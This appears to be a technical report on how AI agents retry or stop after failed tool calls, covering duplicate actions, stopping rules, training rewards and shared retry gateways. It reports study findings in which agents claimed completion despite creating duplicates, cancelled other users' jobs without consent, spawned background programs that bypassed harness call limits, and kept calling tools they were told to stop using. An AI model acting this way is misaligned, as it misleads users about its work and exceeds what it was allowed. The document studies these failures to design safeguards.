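Waiting works very well if delays are short and the harness knows how long they can be. Otherwise, keys work better and take much less time. The exact success rates depend on the delays Li chose, since no one has measured how long timed-out requests stay in progress across real services.

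### Agents use keys when services accept them

In Limbo's original setup, only two of the 11 actions that needed keys accepted them. Li changed the services so that all 11 did. Agents then attached a key in 98% of cases without any other help, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. Agents created no duplicates in the 432 late-request cases where they repeated the action with its original key. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these led to duplicates. In the last two cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both retries created duplicates.

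Keys also prevent duplicates that aren't the agent's fault. Sometimes the network delivers one request twice, and the agent sees only a normal confirmation. This produced duplicates in 74% of cases for the leading models, because no error prompted them to check. In a test of four models, making keys available everywhere cut the rate from 74% to 7%.

Automatic retries by client software can undo an agent's caution. When Li added a layer that retried timeouts and server errors up to three times, as many libraries do, the share of tasks completed without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%. The layer repeated the action before the model saw any error, so the model couldn't check whether the first attempt had worked. Such a layer should retry an action like an order only if it also attaches an idempotency key.

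How often agents duplicate an action also depends on their instructions. Every task in Limbo ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed it for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults where the agent could check whether the action had gone through, mostly because of the weaker models. Users seldom add such a sentence, so the rates in the main tests may be too low for ordinary use. But the test rates apply only after Limbo has introduced a fault, and most real calls don't time out.

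Users also can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate. In 90% of the runs that produced one, the agent said the task was completed, and in 80% it also listed no uncertainties.

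## How can an agent be taught when to stop?

To teach an agent when to stop, a developer must first decide when stopping is right. That depends on how likely another attempt is to work and how much it would burden the user and everyone else who relies on the service.

### A rule for the next attempt

Suppose a service has a fault, and before the agent's first attempt the probability that the fault is temporary is q. If it is temporary, each attempt has a chance r of getting through. If it is persistent, no attempt works. A temporary fault produces k failures in a row with probability (1 − r)^k, and a persistent fault always does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the fault is temporary after k failures is

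q_k = q(1 − r)^k / (q(1 − r)^k + 1 − q).

Let V be the value of success, c the agent's cost per attempt and e the cost of each attempt to other people. Another attempt is worthwhile as long as

q_k · r · V > c + e.

The table uses q = 0.8, r = 0.5 and V = 100.

| Failures so far | Chance that the fault is temporary | Expected gain from another attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40 |
| 1 | 67% | 33 |
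| 2 | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 33% | 17 |
| 4 | 20% | 10 |
| 5 | 11% | 5.6 |
| 6 | 6% | 2.9 |
| 7 | 3% | 1.5 |

The agent should stop after seven failures if each attempt causes it a loss of 2 and causes other people no loss, but after four if each attempt also causes other people a loss of 10.

An agent that ignores the cost to others makes up to three attempts too many. Only a quarter of faults last that long, so it averages about 0.7 extra attempts per fault. These extra attempts gain the user 3 on average, after the agent's own costs, and cost other people 6.9.

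The agent only has to consider the next attempt. Each failure makes a temporary fault less likely, so the expected gain from retrying keeps falling while each attempt uses the same resources. If the next attempt isn't worthwhile, no later one will be either, so a plan to make several can't be better than stopping. If the next attempt is worthwhile, the agent can make it and still stop afterwards.

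Raising the value of success, V, from 100 to 1,000 moves the stopping point only from seven failures to ten when e is zero. A clear error message can matter much more. If a message is 100 times as likely with a persistent fault as with a temporary one, reading it lowers the chance that the fault is temporary from 80% to about 4%, and the agent should stop without another attempt.

### When faults clear with time

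The formula works when each attempt's outcome is independent of the others, as on a network link that randomly drops half of all requests. A restarting server, however, comes back after a few minutes no matter how often the agent calls it.

Suppose an attempt has just failed, the fault is temporary with probability 80%, and half of the remaining temporary faults clear every 10 minutes. An immediate retry has no chance of working. A retry after 10 minutes works 40% of the time, after 20 minutes 60%, and after 30 minutes 70%. Failures close together are also very weak evidence of whether the fault is temporary. Seven more failures within a second leave the probability that it is temporary almost unchanged at 80%, while seven more at 10-minute intervals lower it to 3%, as in the table.

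An agent that considers only an immediate retry would therefore stop too soon. It has to compare different waiting times and account for the harm caused by delay. One retry after 40 minutes has the same 75% chance of success as up to four retries ten minutes apart, which take 2.3 attempts on average. The single retry puts less load on the service, but the user waits longer if the fault clears early.

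During announced maintenance, even looking ten minutes ahead may not be enough, because every attempt will fail until the maintenance ends, and the first one afterwards will probably work.

### What developers' prompts ask for

The simplest way to change how long an agent persists is to change its instructions. Much of the advice model makers publish on this is for agents that stop too soon. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. One of its sample prompts tells the model to "persist until you've completed the task". Another allows the model to stop and ask only if the scope changes significantly, the model is "concretely blocked", the user has a decision to make, or the next action is irreversible or destructive. OpenAI doesn't define "concretely blocked", so the model has to judge whether, for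 example, seven timeouts qualify.

In 2025, Anthropic published a sample prompt that asked Claude to be as persistent and autonomous as possible. The prompt was meant to keep Claude from wrapping up early as it approached its context limit, not to make it repeat failed calls. Early stopping is still a concern, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists it among the topics of a separate guide to Claude Haiku 5.5.

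According to a copy on the website Agentpedia, Google's template for Gemini agents requires an agent to retry a call that fails with a temporary error, unless it has reached an explicit retry limit. After any other error, the agent must change its strategy or inputs. If the developer sets no limit, the agent has to keep retrying an error that looks temporary however often it recurs, even though repeated failures can be a sign that the fault isn't temporary.

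Two older OpenAI guides allow for a retry limit. *Using GPT-5.6* has a template for programs that the model writes to call tools. The program may retry temporary failures at most R times, a number the developer has to choose, and must return a clear report of the failure if a required result is still missing. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* suggests ending a complex prompt with rules for when to retry, fall back on something else, ask or stop, but its detailed examples are about when to stop searching for more evidence.

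None of the three OpenAI guides gives a waiting time between retries, and none reports how the suggested wording affects what agents do after a failed call.

### Agents follow written stopping rules only partly

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such instructions change when agents stop. Its agents answered questions with a search tool that sometimes returned unrelated text. After several useless results in a row, an agent had to choose whether to search again or stop, a choice similar to the one it faces after repeated failed calls. The difference is that each search appeared to work, and the agent could always answer from memory.

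The agents recognised useless results but seldom acted on them. When the researchers asked about each result separately, the agents called 97% to 100% of the failing tool's results useless. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them. When the harness made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

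The researchers then tried several remedies on four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters:

- They told the agent that it had eight actions. The three smaller models then gave most of their answers on the last one. When the researchers doubled the limit, these models moved their answers to the sixteenth action, made about twice as many calls to a failing tool and did no better.
- They charged 0.05 per call against 1 for a correct answer, which corresponds to c = 5 and V = 100. The smaller models did no better than with the limit alone.
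- They wrote the rule into the prompt, telling the agent to answer after five useless results in a row. Two of the four models followed it, and only in part.
- They had the harness enforce the same rule by removing every option except answering.

Enforcement raised success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for all four models and for Haiku across a mix of working, failing and recovering tools. It rarely hurt when the tool recovered or never failed.

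Much of the gain came from making agents stop before they ran out of actions. When the harness labelled results useless at random, as often as the agents had, success was only 1.1 to 2.9 points lower than with the agents' own judgments. The limit of five also suited this test, because tools that recovered did so after at most three failures. Zhang and colleagues note that the rule can make an agent give up just before a tool recovers.

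### Rewards for finished tasks

Training could teach a model when to stop, but a common form of reinforcement learning rewards only the final result. Zhang and colleagues also tested Search-R1, an agent trained this way to answer questions by searching. On 45% of questions, it kept using a failing tool until its budget ran out, and on 27% it answered from memory after one or two searches. It was no more likely to stop after a long run of failures than after a shorter one.

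Rewarding an agent for the final result does little to distinguish useful retries from pointless ones. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines a training method in which the model attempts the same task several times, and every tool call in a run shares the credit or blame for how that run ended. If the answer is wrong, training discourages all the calls in the run, including a retry that worked. By the same logic, if the answer is right, training also encourages any pointless retries in the run.

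Retries were more common in failed runs, so this kind of training could discourage agents from trying to recover at all, and won't necessarily make them over-persistent.

A model can also learn both to give up too early and to make the wrong next call. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) analyses 808 tests in which a trained model failed after a temporary tool error. In 380 of them, the model made no further call and often told the user to try again later. In nearly all the others, it made a wrong call, usually to the same tool with slightly different inputs.

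A version trained on randomly altered tools failed 702 times, giving up in about 240 cases and making a wrong call in about 460. The training made the model much less likely to give up. On balance, roughly three quarters of the cases where it no longer gave up became successes, and the rest became wrong calls.

### Training on faults that need different responses

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on three kinds of customer service task to teach them to match their response to the fault. In some, the agent could recover by retrying. In others, one tool was down throughout, and the agent had to use another that provided the same information. In the rest, every route was blocked, and the agent was meant to hand off the task. Calls to working tools also had a 40% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout or an incorrect value, with a limit on the number of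 faults per task.

A completed task earns a reward of 1, minus 0.02 for each turn after the twelfth. An incomplete one earns up to 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions the agent took. Making the same call three times halves the reward, and making it four times removes it.

A deduction of 0.02 from a reward of 1 is the same ratio as c = 2 to V = 100 in the worked example. But the deduction applies only to completed tasks, so an agent facing a persistent fault loses no reward by making ten more attempts, as long as it varies them. The reward therefore does not penalize these attempts when they are most likely to be wasted.

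The small models in this study seldom recovered by chance, so they had few successes to learn from. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found the same problem in models that had rarely seen anyone switch from the key to the hammer. The Bench2Robust team therefore added notes to the prompt during training. They gave the share of earlier runs that had recovered from each error with each tool, listed alternative tools, and set rules such as retrying at least once before trying anything else.

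The table shows how often a model with 4 billion parameters completed 402 new tasks, with and without this training and the notes.

| Trained on faults | Notes in the prompt | Completed without faults | Completed with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| No | Yes | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| Yes | No | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 63.9% | 40.8% |

Training added 6.3 percentage points when the model had no notes at test time, while the notes alone added 16.8. In a separate comparison, the rules and the list of alternatives raised completion by 10.5 points, and the recovery rates by only 1.7. The notes also made runs longer. On tasks with faults, the untrained model used about 110,000 tokens per task with the notes and 70,000 without them.

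These results come from one training run per model and cover only tasks the agent could complete. They don't show whether the agent learned to stop correctly when every route was blocked. During training, the share of runs in which the agent handed off the task rose from about 24% to 33%, but Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a measure of correct handoffs.

The simulation could also teach habits that work badly with real services:

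- Random faults clear with new attempts and not with time, so the agent gains nothing by waiting after a rate limit.
- A tool never has more than two random faults in a row. A third failure therefore shows that the tool is blocked for good, which it wouldn't outside the simulation.
- A call that times out never takes effect, so the agent has no reason to check for duplicates before repeating it.

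Chen and colleagues warn that training for persistence could make agents retry real services too often, though they intend the penalties for length and repetition to limit this.

### How a reward for stopping can teach early surrender

Bench2Robust gave no reward for a correct handoff, out of concern that one would teach agents to stop too soon. The stopping rule shows when a reward is likely to have that effect.

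Suppose training pays a reward of s whenever the agent stops and reports a problem, whether or not the fault is persistent. By succeeding, the agent gives up that reward, so success is worth only V − s more than stopping. Another attempt is then worthwhile to the agent only if

q_k · r · (V − s) > c + e.

With the earlier numbers and no cost to others, a stopping reward of 50 makes the agent stop after six failures instead of seven. A reward of 90 makes it stop after three, and a reward of 95 makes it not try at all.

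The effect is worse on tasks that the agent finds hard. If each attempt at a temporary fault has only a 5% chance of success, a first attempt is still worthwhile when stopping earns nothing, because the average gain of 4 exceeds the penalty of 2 for trying. With a stopping reward of 50, the agent gives up immediately. This could happen early in training, before the model has learned to do the task, and would leave it with no successes to learn from.

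Training could instead give the reward only when the fault is persistent. In this simple model, that doesn't make the agent stop any earlier, because it can try once more and, if that fails, still stop and get the reward. But it does give the agent a reason to report the problem before the harness cuts it off.

This solution requires the trainer to know which faults are persistent. The designers of a simulation know this because they created the faults. Logs from real services often lack this information, since if an agent stopped after three timeouts, there is no record of whether a fourth attempt would have succeeded.

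### Learning from well-timed stops

A model can also learn to stop by imitating decisions that turned out well. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer, 2025) applies this approach to telephone sales, where the decision is whether to end a conversation rather than whether to repeat a failed call. The paper uses data from 11,627 calls by a European telecommunications firm. Those that didn't lead to a sale lasted almost three minutes on average.

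The objective was to maximise profit from sales minus the cost of the salesperson's time. The best decision is usually easy to work out in hindsight. The salesperson should have left a failed call at the first opportunity and stayed on a call that led to a sale. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to predict these decisions from the transcript up to that point in the call.

When the model could end calls after 60 or 90 seconds, it kept 130 of the 132 sales in calls it hadn't seen before and cut total calling time by 36%. Manzoor and colleagues estimate that the firm could raise sales by 33% if it used the saved time for new calls. A version that could also end calls after 30 seconds cut calling time by 54% and raised expected sales by 37%. These results come from applying the model to recorded calls and haven't been confirmed in a trial with live customers.

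This method works because the model only listens, so its decision to wait doesn't change the rest of the call, and the recording shows what would have happened at every later moment. A retry can change what happens next by adding load, duplicating an action or using up an allowance. Trainers would therefore need a simulator, or a service where they can safely keep retrying after the agent would have stopped.

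Other researchers have trained systems to stop a model's reasoning, which again isn't the same as stopping retries. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, trained a small component to decide when an agent has reasoned enough to choose its next action. They recorded 123,819 stretches of reasoning and had the model choose an action at many points along each one. If the system stops at checkpoint t, its reward is

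γ^t · y,

where y is 1 if the model chooses the same action as it would after its full reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later stops earn less. With γ at 0.99, waiting for one more checkpoint is worthwhile only if it makes the right choice about 1% more likely.

On a simulated shopping website, this setting used 42% fewer reasoning tokens than full reasoning, and the agent completed 42.8% of tasks, compared with 43.0% with full reasoning. But Oh and Lee define the right action as the one the model would eventually have chosen. If a model tends to retry a hopeless call after thinking at length, the system learns to make the same bad decision sooner.

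In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) look for repetition instead. They trained a small model to distinguish reasoning steps that add something new from steps that restate earlier ones, even in different words. When the small model detects a repeated step, the system generates trial answers and stops if they agree and confidence is high. Across five models and five sets of mathematics and science questions, this saved 26.2% of tokens on average without lowering accuracy.

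A similar detector might catch reworded retries, which a simple count of identical calls would miss. However, repeating a line of reasoning seldom adds information, while repeating a call can work if the service has recovered, so the detector would need to account for the error and how much time had passed.

### Tests that reward acting and stopping

AgentAbstain, Liu and colleagues' benchmark of paired tasks, suggests another way to keep agents from giving up too early. An agent has to complete one task in each pair and hold back on the other, so it gains nothing by always stopping, and choosing at random scores at most 25%. The researchers only tested agents on the benchmark, but a trainer could use the same paired scoring as a reward.

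The 17 models had more to learn about stopping than about acting. On average, they passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1% of those where they should have held back. On tasks where the problem appeared only after the agent had started work, 74% of the failures to stop came after a tool's output had shown the agent the problem.

Failed tools were among the easier problems, though scores varied widely. When a normal task was paired with a version in which a tool failed, GPT-5.5 got both right in 76% of pairs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 25%. Whenever GPT-5 could complete the normal version, it also correctly held back when the tool failed.

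Between generations, Claude models became better at holding back by 13 percentage points and Gemini models by 22. GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks but worse at holding back. Developers can evidently improve one ability without the other, though the benchmark can't show which training methods caused these changes.

An agent trained only on these pairs could learn to stop at the first error, even when the fault is temporary. The tools in AgentAbstain always return the same output for the same input in the same state, so repeating a failed call unchanged doesn't help. To teach retrying as well, each pair would need a third version in which the same error clears after a wait or another attempt. ImpasseBench comes closer because it includes both temporary and persistent faults.

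### The cost that rewards leave out

None of the rewards described here includes e, the burden on a service's other users. In Bench2Robust, the reward depends only on the steps and outcome of one run in a simulated shop. The shop has no other customers, so needless calls don't slow anyone else down.

A penalty per step covers some of the agent's own cost, c, and could be raised to include e. But a fixed penalty can't always be right, because e depends on the state of the service. Suppose a server takes a tenth of a second per request and has a queue that will last another minute. If five new requests arrive each second, one extra request at the back of the queue delays about 300 later ones by a tenth of a second each, or 30 seconds in total. On an idle server, the same request delays almost nobody. A penalty high enough for the busy server would make the agent give up too soon on the idle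 one.

Training many agents on a shared service wouldn't by itself teach them to back off. Each agent's retries would lower the rewards of all the others, while the agent itself would bear only a small part of the loss. Many training methods also score a run by comparing it with other runs of the same task, so if congestion lowers all the scores equally, the comparison removes the effect. The trainer would have to reduce each agent's reward for the delay it caused others, which a simulator could calculate from the queue.

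The sales study comes closest to including such a cost. Its charge for staying on a call can equal the revenue the firm could expect from spending that time on another customer. The firm has a reason to count this revenue because it profits from both calls. The study's reward doesn't include the time of the person who answered the phone. Similarly, a company has much more reason to count the delays its agents cause when they call its own database than when they call a regulator's service.

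Even an agent trained with the right charge can't see a real service's queue, so it would have to estimate e from signs such as slow responses, a 503 or a long Retry-After. When those signs are missing, a retry budget in the harness can still limit the load without an estimate of e.

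## Which engineering lessons hold for agents that reason about their retries?

Engineers designed backoff, retry budgets and circuit breakers for client libraries. A library resends the same request, uses almost no resources on each attempt, follows a policy that a developer set in advance, and can randomize its waiting time. An AI agent can differ on all four points.

| What the remedies assume | What an agent may do instead | What needs to change | Basis |
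|---|---|---|---|
| A retry is identical to the first request | Reword it, or try another tool | Count attempts per task, not per request text | Argued |
| A failed attempt leaves the client unchanged | Keep the failure in its history and act on it | Resend after brief faults before the model sees an error | Argued, with conflicting measurements |
| Attempts are cheap, and so is giving up | Resend a long history each time, or lose hours of work by stopping | Let software repeat the call, and save the agent's progress | Costs measured, remedy argued |
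| A developer fixes the policy | Follow the wording of an error, or write a program that retries | Limit traffic where it leaves the company | Behaviour measured in small tests, remedy argued |
| Clients wait for random times | Make the same choice as thousands of copies | Draw the random number outside the model | Measured in simulation |

Load shedding carries over unchanged, because an overloaded server can refuse a request without knowing whether it is a retry.

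### Retries that look like new requests

A retry budget has to recognise retries even when an agent rewords them. Suppose a company sends all its agents' requests through one gateway, which allows retries equal to 10% of new requests. An agent uploads its report 20 times under slightly different titles. If the gateway compares only the text, it counts 20 new requests and no retries, so it refuses nothing and adds two retries to the allowance. To recognise the repeats, the gateway needs a label that stays the same when the wording changes, such as a task identifier that the harness attaches to every call.

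Switching tools causes a similar problem for circuit breakers. A separate breaker for each operation keeps status checks available while uploads fail. But if three upload tools all write to the same failed database, an agent can try them in turn, and each breaker allows several failures before it opens. A single breaker for the database would block all three tools after one series of failures, but clients seldom know which operations share a database.

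Services can also make agents less likely to reword a request by accident when they retry. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as "probabilistic callers" that may retry unexpectedly or send the wrong inputs. In its design, an agent first submits a proposed change for checking. The server can store the proposal and return a short-lived handle, which the agent uses to request the change without writing the content again. The server must also answer excess requests with a consistent 429 error and should specify how long to wait. The paper presents a specification and a reference implementation, and its tests check whether servers follow the rules, not how agents respond to them.

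### What a failed attempt leaves behind

A retry library starts afresh on its second attempt, but an agent retries with the failed call still in its history. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this mathematically and concludes that clearing the history before a retry always reduces the number of attempts needed. If so, the usual calculation that one retry cuts a 1% failure rate to 0.01% underestimates how often agents fail, even when the service's own faults are independent.

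Experiments give conflicting results on whether a record of a call makes a model more likely to repeat it. Woo and colleagues cite tests on very small models in which a record of the failed call raised the probability of repeating it from 6% to 54%. In the *DeLoop* experiments, deleting the record of a call made the model far more likely to repeat it. Clearing the history may keep an agent from copying a failed call, but it may also remove the information that would have led it to stop.

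The harness can avoid the problem for a brief network fault by resending the call before passing an error to the model. If the second attempt works, the failure never enters the history.

### What an attempt costs

A limit of four retries allows much more processing when a model decides on each retry than when a library does. A library uses little more than a connection to repeat a call, but the harness has to resend the history each time a model decides to repeat one. If that history contains 50,000 tokens, four retries process at least 200,000 tokens without caching.

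An agent that gives up can also lose a whole session, whereas a library loses one request. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes running 11 coding agents at once on a single account. Three died after dropped connections or a server error, and each had already used about 45,000 tokens.

A circuit breaker for agents should let the harness pause the task, save its progress and resume later. A standard breaker makes calls fail immediately, which suits a web page that can leave out one feature but may destroy an hour of an agent's work.

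### A policy that depends on wording

A developer can read a library's retry policy in its settings, but an agent's policy depends partly on text that other people write. Xu and Wu and Liu and colleagues found that small changes to the wording of an error message or to the label on a key can change whether and how an agent retries.

This sensitivity makes limits outside the model more important, but it also lets services influence agents through the wording of their error messages. Most retry libraries read only the status code, whereas the words "Wait before retrying." stopped nearly all of Xu and Wu's agents. A regulator could use its error messages to tell agents when uploads will resume, but it couldn't rely on this alone, since some models keep calling a tool after being explicitly told not to.

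Agents can also write programs that retry for them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they started background programs that each requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

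A limit on tool calls would miss nearly all of this traffic. One call can start a program that sends 108,000 requests an hour, but the harness counts only that one call. A limit where traffic leaves the company would count every request, whichever program sent it.

### Copies that choose alike

Jitter works only if clients choose different waiting times, and many ordinary programs don't randomise theirs. Mehan and Saluja searched 200 popular Python projects and found explicit retry code in 23. Of these, 14 had a configuration with no backoff, and 22 never randomised a delay. A developer can usually fix these problems by changing a setting, but it is less obvious how to make thousands of copies of one model choose different delays.

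*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which 16 agents each had one job to complete on either of two simulated servers. Server A could take six jobs per round and server B two. All 16 agents chose A, which rejected ten. All ten then moved to B, which rejected eight, and all eight went back to A. The same thing happened in all 12 groups. When agents couldn't see the counts of other agents' requests, those that were rejected mostly stayed with A, and the jobs finished sooner.

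In a later experiment, server A had just recovered from a failure and nine agents had one round left. The servers could complete eight jobs in total, but only six if every agent chose A. All the agents saw a record showing that A was working again. Some groups also received random numbers with no instructions for using them. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
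|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Giving agents different numbers helped two models a great deal and made little or no difference to the others. The benefit came from the differences between agents, because the groups that shared a number saw the same set of prompts overall. More reasoning didn't solve the problem by itself. Sol reasoned at medium effort and still sent every request to A when it had no number.

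Models could follow a rule that told every agent what to do. When Ezaki and colleagues told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use B and the rest to use A, Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. Luna did worse with a rule that left the rest free to choose, because too many of those agents also picked B.

These agents chose where to send a request, not how long to wait. But if copies of an agent all decided to wait two minutes, they would also retry at the same time. Jitter therefore still works for agents if the harness picks each waiting time at random and enforces it.

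### HiveMind puts one gateway in front of many agents

If the harness should control waiting, it makes sense for agents that share an account to share that control too. HiveMind is a proxy that sits between a group of agents and their model provider. It limits how many requests are in progress at once, using a rule adapted from TCP. If c is the current limit, the next one is

- min(C_max, c + 0.5) if the average response time is within a target
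- max(C_min, c × 0.5) if responses are slower than the target, or after a 429, a 502 or a dropped connection.

The proxy backs off faster than it recovers. With a maximum of ten, two errors in a row cut the limit to 2.5, and it takes 15 good readings to climb back to ten.

HiveMind also retries failed requests itself, tracks the provider's rate limits and gives each agent a token budget. A circuit breaker opens when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, waits ten seconds and then lets one request through as a test.

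Agyemang and colleagues tested the proxy on a simulated model provider. Each simulated agent had to make a series of calls, and its run ended if it hit an error it couldn't recover from.

| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors | Agents that died without HiveMind | Agents that died with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
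| 50 | 50 | None | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| 10, with slow spells | 60 | None | 100% | 0% |

These differences are large, but the agents without HiveMind didn't retry. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents retrying separately would send their requests at the same time and hit the rate limit again. That is plausible if the waits aren't random, but the experiment didn't test it. The comparison therefore shows that central retries are better than none, but not whether they are better than separate retries with random waits.

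The researchers then switched off parts of the system in the 11-agent test. Seven agents died without retries, and nine died with only a cap on simultaneous requests. One died without the rule that raises and halves the limit, compared with none under the complete system. That difference could be chance, because the complete system lost two of 11 agents in the main test.

HiveMind's value on a real overloaded service is also uncertain. On two local model servers, every agent finished with or without it, because those servers queue requests instead of rejecting them.

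### Agents that have to share

Agents could instead negotiate over a limited resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well they do this, though not with retries. Users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. In some runs, one coordinating agent served everyone. In others, each user had a separate agent, with or without a way to exchange messages.

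The computing budget is closest to a shared retry budget. Between 4 and 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight, and the budget was too small to run every job. Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value as a coordinator, 30% as a team that could exchange messages and 7% as a team that couldn't. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 32%, 12% and 2%.

As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, cancelled or shrank others' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. If agents had to divide a retry budget themselves, some might leave it unused while others took more than their share.

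A lead agent helped teams of every size with the computing budget. In the booking tests, however, giving a lead sole control of the final step made almost no difference. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases, 47% honoured the user's request with a lead and 46% did when rerun unchanged. The agent making the booking often acted before reading its messages. A software check that blocked the final step until the agent had read them raised the figure to 73%.

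Separate agents don't always do worse than a coordinator. In the clinic, detailed instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, but those instructions were specific to booking urgent patients. The booking result suggests that giving retries a single owner helps only if that owner has up-to-date information before it acts.

### One outage, counted twice

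Suppose a company has 100 sites and uses one agent per site to file the monthly inspection report. At 2 p.m. the regulator's service starts refusing every request immediately with a 503, and keeps doing so for an hour.

In the first stack, every layer retries without information about the others.

| Layer | Tries | Requests reaching the regulator, per report |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 2 | 2 |
| Client library | 3 | 6 |
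| Harness | 3 | 18 |
| Model | 4 | 72 |
| Orchestrating agent | 2 | 144 |
| Employee | 2 | 288 |

The 100 reports produce 28,800 requests. If they all fall within the hour, none succeeds. Each agent run takes five model calls, four to try the upload and one to report failure. With four runs per report, the company pays for 2,000 model calls, not counting the orchestrating agent's own calls.

The numbers are invented, but real harnesses also multiply retries. The harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* tries a failed model request three times in each of six rounds, or 18 times in all, even though its developer set out to keep layers from repeating one another's retries.

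In the second stack, the company turns off retries in every layer except a shared gateway, which has a budget of one retry every 30 seconds for all 100 agents together. Each agent makes one attempt, for a total of 100 requests. The gateway keeps the reports and resends them one at a time, making about 120 retries in the hour. The regulator receives about 220 requests, less than 1% of the earlier total.

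The gateway also tells each model that the service is down for everyone, that the gateway has stored the report and will submit it before the deadline if the service returns, and that the model shouldn't call the tool again. The model passes this on to the employee and ends its run. Each report takes two model calls, for a total of 200. When a test succeeds, the gateway sends the remaining reports at two per second and finishes in under a minute.

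Putting the gateway in sole charge of retries wouldn't achieve this without the shared budget. If the gateway let each agent test the service every 30 seconds, the regulator would still receive about 12,000 requests. The plain message mainly saves model calls, since the gateway would protect the regulator even if the models kept trying. A circuit breaker that opened after ten failures could also reduce the first attempts from 100 to about ten if the agents started one after another.

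The tight budget causes little delay on an ordinary day. If five of the 100 uploads fail at random, the gateway resends them all within two and a half minutes. Mehan and Saluja's simulation also supports limits of this kind. Both a circuit breaker and an adaptive retry budget kept peak load at about 1.01 times normal, compared with 1.34 times for ordinary retries, and their success rates were at most one percentage point lower than with no retries.

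If the service timed out instead of refusing requests, the count would be the same, but the gateway would have to reuse each report's idempotency key or check whether the report had already been filed before resending it. A shared gateway can also fail, and then none of the 100 agents can file anything.

### The case for fixed limits outside the model

The gateway in this example follows rules that a developer wrote, regardless of the model's reasoning. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* similarly advises developers to sort failures into those worth retrying and those that need another response. It also recommends exponential backoff with full jitter and two retry budgets. One caps retries within a single run, and the other counts retries across all runs and rejects further retries once the total is used up. AWS warns that limits on single runs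 don't protect the whole system.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* adds circuit breakers whose state every agent can read. It suggests stopping calls to a service when half of them fail within 60 seconds or five in a row time out, and then testing the service every 30 seconds. AWS offers these settings as examples and reports no measurements of how well they work. It also recommends that the agent tell its user when it falls back on a worse tool or model.

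The main argument for fixed limits is that a model may not follow its own judgment or its instructions. In the search experiments of Zhang, Wan and colleagues, a stopping rule worked reliably only when the harness enforced it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes the same problem from a developer's experience. The model duplicated its closing messages just as often after a prompt told it not to repeat itself.

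### The case for judgment inside the model

Fixed rules depend on identifying what went wrong, which software often can't do without interpreting the error text. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) examined 21 failures from ten servers that offer tools to agents, comparing the fields that ordinary code can read directly with the text meant for a model or a person.

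| What the response revealed | From the fields alone | From the text as well |
|---|---|---|
| That the call had failed | 18 | 21 |
| A broad type of response, such as correcting the request | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| Whether and when a repeat would be safe | 0 | 0 |

A client that ignored the text would have missed three failures and never learned the specific cause of any. But Mehan caused only failures that were safe to cause, mostly by calling tools that didn't exist or sending invalid inputs. The sample contains no rate limits, outages or timeouts, the faults backoff is meant to handle.

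The results therefore support using a model to interpret mistakes in a request. AWS lists invalid inputs among the failures not worth retrying, which is right if the agent would repeat the same call, but not if it can correct the input first.

The last row is a problem for both approaches. If the service never gave a guarantee, a model can't establish one by reasoning. Models also don't always respond sensibly to an error they have read, as the ImpasseBench results showed.

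### Dividing the work

A third approach divides decisions between the harness and the model according to the information each has. The harness handles transport faults, such as refused connections, brief rate limits and overloaded servers. The model handles mistakes in the request and decides whether the goal is still worth pursuing. Hard limits on time, money and traffic apply to both.

For the inspection report, the harness would time short waits and resend the upload without involving the model. If the service rejected a date, the model would correct it. If the service announced a long closure, the harness would stop retrying and pass the announcement to the model, which would work out how the closure affected the deadline and tell the employee.

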